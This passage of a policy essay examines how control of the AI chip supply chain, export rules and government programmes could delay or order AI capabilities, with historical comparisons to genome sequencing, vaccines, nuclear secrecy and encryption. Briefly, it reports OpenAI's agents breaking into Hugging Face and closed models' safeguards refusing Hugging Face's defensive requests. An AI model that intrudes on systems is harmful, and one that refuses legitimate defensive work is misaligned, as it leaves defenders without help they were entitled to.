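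Finding more vulnerabilities would do little to shorten that period. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security and the $1 billion that OpenAI offers defenders both consist of credits for using the companies' models, which, as TNW points out, don't supply maintainers. Funding people to review patches and hospitals to install them would probably reduce exposure more than another thousand reports.

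The dashboard also strengthens the case for rewriting old code, as *The Great Refactor* proposes. About two thirds of the officially numbered flaws Anthropic had listed publicly by November were memory-safety errors, the kind the proposal is meant to remove.

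## What control of the chip supply chain can and cannot change

The head start defenders got in 2026 lasts only until people outside the selected group have an equally good model. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers say a shortage of computing power keeps them behind. Whoever controls the supply of AI chips may therefore affect how long such head starts last. IFP goes further and argues that American dominance of the supply chain lets the United States remain the key decision-maker about AI's future.

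### Who controls each stage

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. A chokepoint is a place in the network where a few organisations control the flow. It gives them lasting power only if customers cannot find or build a replacement for what they supply, so how easily a supplier can be replaced matters as much as its market share.

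Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. China cannot buy these machines, so its chipmakers use older ones and expose each layer several times, which adds steps and ruins more chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis, points out that Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung both once made chips at the 7-nanometre level this way, so the method works, though at a higher cost.

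Other factory equipment is easier to replace. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools. But since mid-2024, sales there by the five largest foreign suppliers have fallen about 3% a year, while sales by the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown 36% a year. One of the Chinese suppliers, Naura, makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines.

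TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. Its capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their advanced production to 2 nanometres. China can make more chips at its present level by building factories and reducing defects, but without better machines it will struggle to make finer ones.

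AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The Chinese company CXMT is only two to three years behind the leaders in ordinary memory. It planned to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven.

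Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI processors, shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processor parts for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are poor and Ascend gets a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity. With half the capacity and a 50% yield, the number could exceed 6 million. Even that number would overstate China's gain, because Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computation, and a memory shortage could leave many of the parts unused.

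Data centres get built where chips are available. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China 15%. China is short of chips rather than electricity, so if it could make enough chips, it could soon put them to use. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough power by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. Because Chinese chips are less efficient, those data centres would provide about as much computing as 110 gigawatts of data centres equipped with Nvidia chips.

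Control is strongest over the machines that make chips and weakest over models, which are the easiest part of the chain to replace because many companies already use several at once. Since 2023, every model that has advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's index of general capability has been American, but Chinese models have followed within three to fourteen months. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, and American models for 31%.

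### Why denying chips leaves each developer's order alone

The same chips can train a model to attack software, repair it, design proteins or write advertisements. A government that blocks their sale delays all of these capabilities together. Blocking sales changes who reaches a capability and when, but does not by itself change which capability comes first.

Suppose there are two developers, a leader and a follower. A model learns to write attacks once its developer can use a certain amount of effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, and learns to write repairs at twice that amount. The leader reaches the first level today and doubles its effective computing power every six months. The follower has half as much as the leader and grows just as fast, until a government denies it chips and reduces it to an eighth of the leader's amount.

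| | Can write attacks | Can write repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Follower, with free access to chips | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Follower, denied chips | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| Follower, denied chips and doubling only every nine months | Month 27 | Month 36 |

Attacks come before repairs in every row. If denial also slows the follower's growth, it lengthens the gap between them from six months to nine.

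Denying chips to the follower does change the order in which the two developers' capabilities arrive. With free access to chips, the follower can attack in month 6, just as the leader learns to repair, so hospitals in the leader's country have no time to install the repairs. If the follower has to wait until month 18, those hospitals have a year to install them.

Denial protects hospitals in the leader's country but leaves those in the follower's country worse off. If the follower's hospitals depend on their own country's models, they get repairs in month 24 instead of month 12, while the leader has been able to attack since month 0. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency", because Americans could see flaws in Chinese systems but China could not see flaws in American ones. The leader could reduce the problem by publishing patches for software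 that both countries use.

A longer lag also leaves some defenders in the leader's own country with weaker tools. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then contained the attack using GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. If chip controls had delayed that model by a year, Hugging Face would have had to use an older one.

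One exception is that a shortage of chips may change the order in which a developer builds capabilities, because it has to be more selective about what it trains. Rhodium Group argues that American controls pushed Chinese companies towards cheap, efficient models that many people can use. But the developer still chooses what to train, and a government that denies it chips cannot ensure that it chooses repairs.

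### Using a longer buffer

Chip controls could still affect the order indirectly, most obviously by lengthening the adaptation buffer. The length of the delay depends on how quickly a follower can make up for missing chips. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and the follower's stock of chips doubles every year. Cutting that stock in half would then set the follower back by about five months. To set it back by a year, the controls would have to remove about 82% of its chips.

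Five extra months help only if people use them. At the rate seen after Glasswing, open-source maintainers would clear only about a tenth of the backlog from Anthropic's reports in that time. IFP similarly writes of its own policy that export controls "can't maintain our advantage forever" and will be a poor use of effort unless the country uses the lead they provide.

Export controls also do not stop an American company from ending the buffer by releasing an open-weight model with the same ability. Chinese developers would then not need the chips to train their own.

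### Attaching conditions to chips and cloud access

A country that sells chips can also set conditions on how customers use them. The American government did this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a narrow exemption for commercial recommender systems that do not generate content. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to choose what to show people.

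The exemption shows that a government can treat one use of a chip differently from another. A stricter condition might require anyone training a large model on American chips to test it for dangerous abilities and give it to software maintainers before releasing it. Defenders could then get new models first from every company that depends on those chips, including companies outside the United States.

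Such conditions work best when the uses are easy to tell apart. A data centre's operator may be able to tell a recommender system from a language model, but it cannot separate learning to attack from learning to repair when both happen in one training run. The rule also does not cover projects below its threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips could perform the roughly 3.1 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 in about twelve days. A specialised model for finding one kind of software flaw might need much less computation.

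In early 2025 Rhodium Group expected proposals for closer control, including tracking individual chips and preventing unauthorised buyers from linking many chips into one large cluster. These measures would make limits on the size of training runs easier to enforce, but they would not restrict what a model learns in a permitted run. Each new condition also gives customers another reason to prefer Huawei once it has chips to sell.

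### Reserving computing time for protection

A government with influence over the chip supply could set aside computing time for protective work. The United States already allocates chips by country. Its 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200 chip capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. An earlier rule would have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Neither measure set aside computing time for protective work.

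The reserve might have to be very large to reverse the order of two capabilities. In the earlier spillover example, general progress adds 10 points a year, attacks need 20 points and repairs need 25. Suppose a government moves a share of all computing from general training to training for repairs, where it adds just as many points. If none of the gain spills over to attacks, repairs come first only when the share is above 20%. The share has to exceed a third at 40% spillover and a half at 60%. Repairs arrive no earlier than they would without the reserve, but they come first because the reserve slows everything else, including attacks.

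Computing directed at one skill may improve that skill more than general training does. If each unit did three times as much for repairs, a share of about 14% would be enough at 40% spillover. Leading companies would still strongly resist giving up that much of their computing.

A much smaller reserve could help people use existing models. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, for example, cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a leading model. But the reserve would not supply people to check the results, and neither do the credits that Anthropic and OpenAI offer defenders.

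### Limiting training more than use

Nvidia's H20 chip shows how a limit can make training harder while still letting people run existing models. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with the 2023 controls. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but it reads its memory about 20% faster.

Those two speeds matter for different tasks. When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip must reread the model's parameters for each short piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. During training, the chip processes many pieces of text at once and can reuse the parameters it has read, so arithmetic speed matters more. If a model's parameters occupy 70 gigabytes, an H20 could read them all about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. In training, the H100 could be nearly seven times as fast. Serving many users at once reduces the H20's advantage,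 because the chip can then reuse parameters as it does in training.

A country with plenty of H20s could therefore use published models widely but would need longer to produce new ones. It would have access to known tools, both protective and harmful, but would be slower to develop capabilities that nobody has yet released. A large stock of these chips could also run thousands of attacking agents.

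Newer training methods have weakened the distinction. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to work through problems at length before answering, and Rhodium Group notes that it did better when it had more computing power for this reasoning. Developers train such models partly by having them generate huge numbers of attempted solutions, a task the H20 does well. A limit designed to restrict training may therefore restrict much less of it now.

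### What Washington has done since 2022

American policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Main change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls cover the H100 and similar chips, and American engineers have to leave China's advanced chip factories | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extend to the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia had sold in China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls cover high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking tools | Tighter |
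| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion rule" sets up worldwide licensing for chips and for the parameters of closed leading models | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The government announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser on paper |
| July 2025 | The government says that it will license H20 sales after all | Looser |
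| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls cover computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and BIS formally repeals the diffusion rule | Tighter |

The diffusion rule was the most ambitious attempt to control where AI is developed. It gave 18 countries unrestricted access to chips, continued the effective ban on exports to China, and set caps and security requirements for almost everyone else. Its repeal also removed the control on exporting models' parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was the part of the rule closest to regulating capabilities directly, since a government could in principle restrict one model and allow another.

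The H200 shows that one government's decision may settle little. In December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, reversing the earlier policy. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that licensed sales of chips from the H200's generation reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. But Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

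### Smuggled and rented chips

Many restricted chips seem to have reached Chinese developers anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have entered China. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, nearly as many as Huawei will make in 2027 by Rhodium Group's low estimate. Smugglers try to avoid being counted, so SemiAnalysis's estimate could be far too high or far too low.

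Renting chips abroad was often easier than smuggling them, because Chinese companies could use chips in Singapore or Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP estimated rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. IFP supports export controls, so it has some reason to emphasise gaps in them. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy.

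The November rule is meant to close this route. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up computing across linked data centres, so a cloud company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its machines between buildings. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licences now, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China.

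It is too early to tell how well the rule works. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, and BIS will take public comments until 18 January. SemiAnalysis says that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared, and expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and run their models abroad. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so much of the business could still continue.

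### Whether the controls explain the lag

Chinese developers blame their lag mainly on a lack of computing power. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions. He also said that the shortage hurts recruitment, because researchers prefer laboratories where they can run more experiments. Liang had an incentive to tell investors that he lacked chips rather than ideas, but Alibaba and Zhipu have made similar statements.

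In April 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI computing as China. By a rough calculation using the earlier assumptions about algorithms and chips, that gap would put a follower about 11 months behind, which is within Epoch AI's range of 3 to 14 months. The agreement may be partly luck, because national totals are a poor guide to how much computing one developer can use for one model.

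Other evidence suggests that the controls have had a limited effect on models. American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, but Rhodium Group finds that the gap in capability between American and Chinese models narrowed over this period. Chinese developers found more efficient algorithms, evaded the controls, and trained models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Nobody knows how large the gap would be if the United States had never restricted chips.

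Because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, their lag is also a reasonable guide to how long a capability is available only from companies that can refuse customers. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for computer security falls within the general range. The lower end of the general range matters most for protection, because a hospital that plans for the average delay will be unprepared if a model arrives in three months.

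### Whether controls buy time or use it up

IFP's main argument for controls is that they gain time. It also makes a political argument, citing China's use of AI for mass surveillance as an example of what a Chinese lead might spread.

Critics reply that the controls speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. The rapid growth of Chinese toolmakers fits this view, as does CXMT's rise since 2024 from 10% to over 16% of the world's capacity for ordinary memory, although a worldwide shortage also helped CXMT by raising prices. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and by obstructing H200 imports it showed it will protect that industry even when American chips are available. Selling China more chips would therefore probably slow those efforts less than Nvidia suggests.

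How much it matters that China replaces foreign chips with its own depends on when the most dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose controls set Chinese developers back by five months until China can make enough chips for itself, but also cause China to reach that point in 2031 instead of 2035. If the most dangerous capabilities arrive in 2028, the controls are useful and the later loss of leverage matters little. If they arrive in 2033, the setback will have ended and the United States will have lost leverage it would otherwise still have. People who expect rapid progress in AI therefore have a much better reason to support strict controls than people who expect it to take decades.

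Poor execution can waste the time as well. Newspapers reported the planned restrictions on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to stockpile.

Rhodium Group also questioned several assumptions behind American policy in early 2025, and its later research shows how some have fared. The assumption that controls would keep America's lead in hardware has held up well. The assumption that they would confine Chinese AI to its home market has been right about cloud services, since Chinese providers have won almost no business abroad, but wrong about models, which people anywhere can download. The belief that American companies could stop rivals from profiting from their research looks weak after the growth of distillation.

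### China's counter-leverage

The supply chain begins before ASML, with raw materials. Chipmaking machines contain powerful magnets, most of which need small amounts of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium, and China refines nearly all of both. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials that Rhodium Group considers critical. It also produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cables that data centres need in large quantities, and 99% of its primary low-purity gallium, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

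Beijing has used this position repeatedly. In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, China banned exports of several minerals to the United States (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and added more controls in October. One October measure would have required a Chinese licence for foreign-made magnets, and products containing them, if as little as 0.1% of the content was Chinese dysprosium or terbium. China could hardly have enforced this everywhere, but it could have made an example of a few companies.

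These threats worked at least once. The Straits Times reports that Chinese export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. The two governments then agreed to a truce, and China suspended many of the restrictions. It has extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027, but the truce and the pause on its newer rare-earth controls expire on 10 January. China says the November chip rule broke an understanding between the two presidents, and it has threatened countermeasures.

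Rare-earth controls would hurt China too. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing should hold off on new ones because they would destroy the truce, and Beijing needs to prevent further American restrictions. Using the controls often would also encourage other countries to open mines and refineries. But those mines take about eight years to develop, so China will probably keep much of its leverage until at least 2030. An American government that wants several years of strict chip controls has to expect rare-earth shortages during that time.

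### What America's allies could do separately

IFP says the United States controls the chain "together with our allies", and those allies hold several of its most important parts. The Netherlands could stop new extreme ultraviolet machines from reaching any country, because the only supplier is Dutch. Its influence over China now depends more on the older machines already there, which need regular servicing. By early 2025 the Dutch and Japanese governments had restricted spare parts and upgrades but were unwilling to ban servicing. Their companies argued that if servicing were banned, Chinese engineers, many of whom know the machines well, would take over the work, and foreign suppliers would no longer see what Chinese factories were doing.

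Japan has less power to restrict sales of most chipmaking machines on its own, because its toolmaker Tokyo Electron has American and, increasingly, Chinese competitors. But an American restriction achieves much less if Japan keeps selling what American companies may not. Several allies can weaken a ban this way, even though none of them could impose it alone.

South Korea has more power over the supply of memory than the United States does. If South Korea resumed sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, the United States could directly withhold only Micron's 15% of the world's supply. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips depended entirely on Korean memory, so those sales would remove what may be the tightest limit on Chinese chip output. Taiwan has similar power over fabrication, because TSMC could make far better processors for Chinese designers than SMIC can.

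In practice, these governments have limited freedom. Washington claims authority over foreign products that contain or depend on American technology, and it can threaten to impose tariffs or reduce military support. Under the November rule, TSMC needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer has American approval. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the rule appeared. Congress has also been considering the MATCH Act, which would force the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories. China could respond by withholding the tungsten, molybdenum or magnets that toolmakers need.

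Allies that control parts of the chip supply chain could ask for something in return for their cooperation. Europe got access to Claude Mythos only after a standoff, even though every advanced AI chip depends on Dutch machines. The Dutch government could cooperate on servicing these machines only if European software maintainers receive new American models at the same time as American maintainers. This would not change which capabilities models gain first, but it would let more defenders prepare before attackers have the same tools.

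## Government tools for single capabilities, and how past attempts went

Limits on chips delay every capability together, so a government that wants one capability to arrive earlier or later than the rest needs a narrower tool. It can fund particular research, promise to buy a particular product, keep particular findings secret, or check a physical step that people must take to act on an AI model's output. Governments have tried all of these on other technologies, and in the 1980s the United States and Japan spent heavily on AI itself. Judging any of these attempts requires estimating what would have happened without it, and whether it changed the order of advances or only their speed.

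### Public research money

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the whole human genetic sequence in 15 years for about $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years early. IFP calls this "selective acceleration" and says the government saw the danger of companies patenting genetic sequences and built a public resource to prevent it. The motives were more mixed. The Department of Energy promoted the project in the 1980s partly because it wanted to detect mutations caused by radiation. The National Institutes of Health, the project's other main American funder, applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments in the early 1990s and dropped them in 1994.

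Somebody would probably have sequenced the human genome even without the public project. In 1998 a company called Celera began a rival effort, planning to sell access to its data, and both groups announced drafts in June 2000. Celera used the public project's data, so it would have taken longer alone, but perhaps only a few years longer.

The project had a larger effect on who could use the sequence. From 1996 the public laboratories posted new data online within a day. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start, and found that Celera's temporary ownership reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. So the project sped up the sequencing somewhat and gave all researchers free access to data they might otherwise have had to buy or do without.

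The project was less successful at getting legal protections in place first, which shows that funding early research on a risk does not ensure early legislation. It spent 3% to 5% of its budget on ethical and legal questions, but Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, five years after the sequence was finished.

The closest current American programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission received more than 5,000 proposals in its first year and started 297 projects.

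In October 2026 the department gave $159 million to 12 of the larger projects, an average of about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes work on fusion energy, geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth extraction, particle physics and chips that survive intense radiation. One project will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train models on it. This project changes starting conditions in the way IFP recommends, and it resembles the Human Genome Project more than the others do.

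Support for so many fields will mostly speed up science in general. It changes the order of capabilities only where a project creates data or tools that help one field much more than neighbouring fields. Few of the 12 projects have an obvious protective purpose, but faster extraction of rare earths could weaken China's hold over chipmaking materials.

Even the effect on speed is hard to estimate. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. Some of that money would have gone to similar research anyway. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. If the reports are right, part of the gain in AI projects comes at the expense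 of other science.

The funding is also uncertain. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor", but Congress funds it one year at a time. Both chambers rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, but as of late November 2026 Congress had not passed a budget, and the department was operating on the previous year's funding.

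### What became of the Launch Sequence

IFP published 16 *Launch Sequence* proposals in 2025 and another in May 2026. In January 2026, it described what had happened to the first 16. The table combines that account with later announcements.

| Proposal | Aim | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs | Fund independent research teams instead of small projects | A federal programme worth $1.5 billion over ten years, and a bill with support from both parties |
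| Biotech's Lost Archive | Train AI on regulators' records of failed drugs | A philanthropic fund to buy such documents from companies |
| The Replication Engine | Automate checks of published research | A bill in preparation |
| The Great Refactor | Rewrite critical open-source code | Grants to explore founding a nonprofit |
| Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Collect data for spotting new outbreaks | The proposal's author is expanding sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory |
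| The Infinity Project | Use AI for mathematical proof and verification | The author is building tools at DARPA |
| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Protect AI models from theft by foreign states | The author is working on it at RAND |

This is a good record for a think tank, though IFP compiled most of it and is one of the funders of the Great Refactor grants. The largest success, the X-Labs programme, is also the least protective. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, opened the programme in May 2026 with scientific instruments and quantum computer components as its first topics. In September NSF added AI for physical systems and was still inviting proposals.

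The new programme is small compared with the cuts proposed for NSF. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* notes that these would remove more than half of the agency's funding. X-Labs will cost an average of $150 million a year. NSF's annual budget has been about $9 billion, so losing half of it would take away roughly 30 times as much as X-Labs adds.

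Seven of the 17 proposals concern security. IFP reported new money for only one of these, the Great Refactor, and that money pays for exploring an organisation rather than for rewriting code. The other security proposals in the table came from people who already worked in those fields and would probably have continued without IFP. The early results therefore speed up science more clearly than they prioritise protection.

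Some of the Great Refactor may also happen without a dedicated nonprofit. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which began before IFP's proposal, aims to translate code automatically from C, which lacks memory safety, into Rust, which has it. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a free tool that uses language models to translate the code and then tests whether the new program behaves like the old one. The company behind Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, is also interested. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation*, a 2026 post on Ubuntu's forum, explains that rewriting mature C code has long been expensive and risky.

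Companies and DARPA are building the tools, so translation will probably become cheap whatever IFP does. IFP could still change which code people translate first. It wants to begin with widely used libraries that have few resources and a history of severe flaws. A company has little reason to pay to translate these if its competitors would benefit equally.

### Guaranteed purchases and faster approval

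A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a vaccine factory. Suppose the factory costs $200 million, an approved vaccine would bring in $500 million, and the chance of approval is 30%. Building early is worth 0.3 × 500 − 200, a loss of $50 million on average. Waiting for approval is worth 0.3 × (500 − 200), a gain of $90 million. So the company will wait, even if many people die while the factory is being built after approval. It would build early if a government paid at least $140 million towards the factory whether or not the vaccine worked.

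Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, changed this calculation for Covid vaccines. The government paid several companies for trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It guaranteed others a buyer. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised their vaccine. Regulators did so in December. IFP says development took nine months, less than a tenth of the usual time. Full approval took until August 2021.

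Scientists had done much of the hardest work years earlier. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the building blocks of RNA made the immune system much less likely to attack it. In the following decade, scientists studying another coronavirus learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. DARPA began supporting the vaccine company Moderna in 2013. A 2023 study in the medical journal *BMJ* found that almost $32 billion of American public money had gone to mRNA vaccines by 2022. About 1% of it, $337 million, paid for the pre-pandemic research on which the rest depended.

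Vaccines would have arrived without Warp Speed, though probably some months later and with fewer doses available at first. Moderna's first trial began two months before the programme did. BioNTech had been working on its vaccine since January 2020 and also received German support.

The programme shortened the exposure period but could not put the vaccine before the virus, because the virus was already spreading. About 350,000 Americans had died of Covid by the end of 2020. To have the vaccine first, governments would have had to spend far more before anyone knew which virus was coming.

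AI policy has few equivalents so far. X-Labs pays teams when they reach agreed milestones, the AI Cyber Challenge offered prizes for repairing software, and the fund based on *Biotech's Lost Archive* buys documents that already exist. None of these guarantees a market for a finished protective product. A government could guarantee one by promising a fixed payment for each memory-safe program that hospitals install.

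Approving a treatment can take as long as developing it. IFP's 2026 call for proposals suggests that regulators could approve a drug-delivery method once, instead of fully reviewing it again for each new drug that uses it. This would let AI-designed treatments reach patients sooner, but most of those treatments would not protect anyone from AI.

Companies also have to trust the buyer. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, less than five years after mRNA vaccines were Warp Speed's main success. A firm asked to spend ten years on protective AI would want a contract that a new administration cannot easily cancel.

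### Secrecy and denial

IFP uses nuclear weapons as its example of holding a technology back. Franklin Roosevelt classified all research on nuclear fission in 1942, and the United States later led efforts to prevent the weapons from spreading. IFP says they spread more slowly than most experts expected. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

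The secrecy worked less well than this suggests, partly because hiding a field can alert a competent rival to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become military, and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. Spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union designs. It tested a bomb in 1949, though American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date.

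Control over materials lasted longer. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large, expensive plants. Such plants took more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the laboratory that designed the bombs took about 4%. A country that stole the designs still needed the plants, and other governments could often detect them, refuse to sell equipment or threaten sanctions.

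Nobody knows how many countries would have built nuclear bombs without these controls. Some never wanted the bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection instead. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes and stopped under American pressure, so policy made at least some difference.

With nuclear technology, government action also put the dangerous use first. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, and the first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954. Building a bomb was harder in some ways, but wartime governments wanted it more. Later efforts to promote peaceful uses helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for research.

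American controls on encryption in the 1990s are the opposite case. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally allowed companies to export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for computers to search. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key, which Americans could already use within the United States, has 2^88 times as many possible values.

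US export controls could not keep strong encryption from determined foreigners. Researchers had published the main methods in the 1970s, and companies outside the United States sold their own products. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. The government removed most of the controls in 2000.

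The controls mainly took protection from ordinary users of web browsers, who did not know their version was weak. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export keys, which programmers had never removed. Without the controls, strong encryption would probably have become standard earlier and this flaw would not have existed. The government delayed a protective technology to keep its own ability to spy, which is one reason people do not trust governments to choose which technologies come first.

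AI has features of both cases:

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption in the 1990s | Training a leading AI model | Using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Many advanced chips | A few chips |
| Can someone send it over the internet? | The designs only | Yes | The finished model, if stolen or published | Yes |
| Number of capable suppliers | Very few | Many | Few | Many |
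| Main civilian demand | Electricity, from a separate product | Very large, for the same product | Very large, for the same product | Very large, for the same product |

Training a leading model resembles building a nuclear bomb because the necessary equipment is expensive and comes from few suppliers. Once the model's parameters are public, past attempts to control encryption are a much better guide to how well governments can restrict it.

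The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious weakness even before an AI model is released. Restricting enriched uranium does the public little harm because very few people need it, but millions of people want capable AI for ordinary work, and some of the abilities a government might restrict also protect them. A government that restricts AI too broadly could repeat the mistake it made with encryption.

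### Programmes aimed at AI itself

Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982. It wanted computers that could reason with knowledge and converse in ordinary language, and it based the project on logic programming, in which a program draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. Over ten years the project spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. It built working machines that processed many logical steps in parallel, but few customers wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap.

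The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA ran for ten years at a cost of about $1 billion. Its three military goals were a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA published a timetable showing when computer vision, speech recognition and automated reasoning should reach the level each goal required. This is probably the closest precedent for a government trying to schedule the order of AI capabilities.

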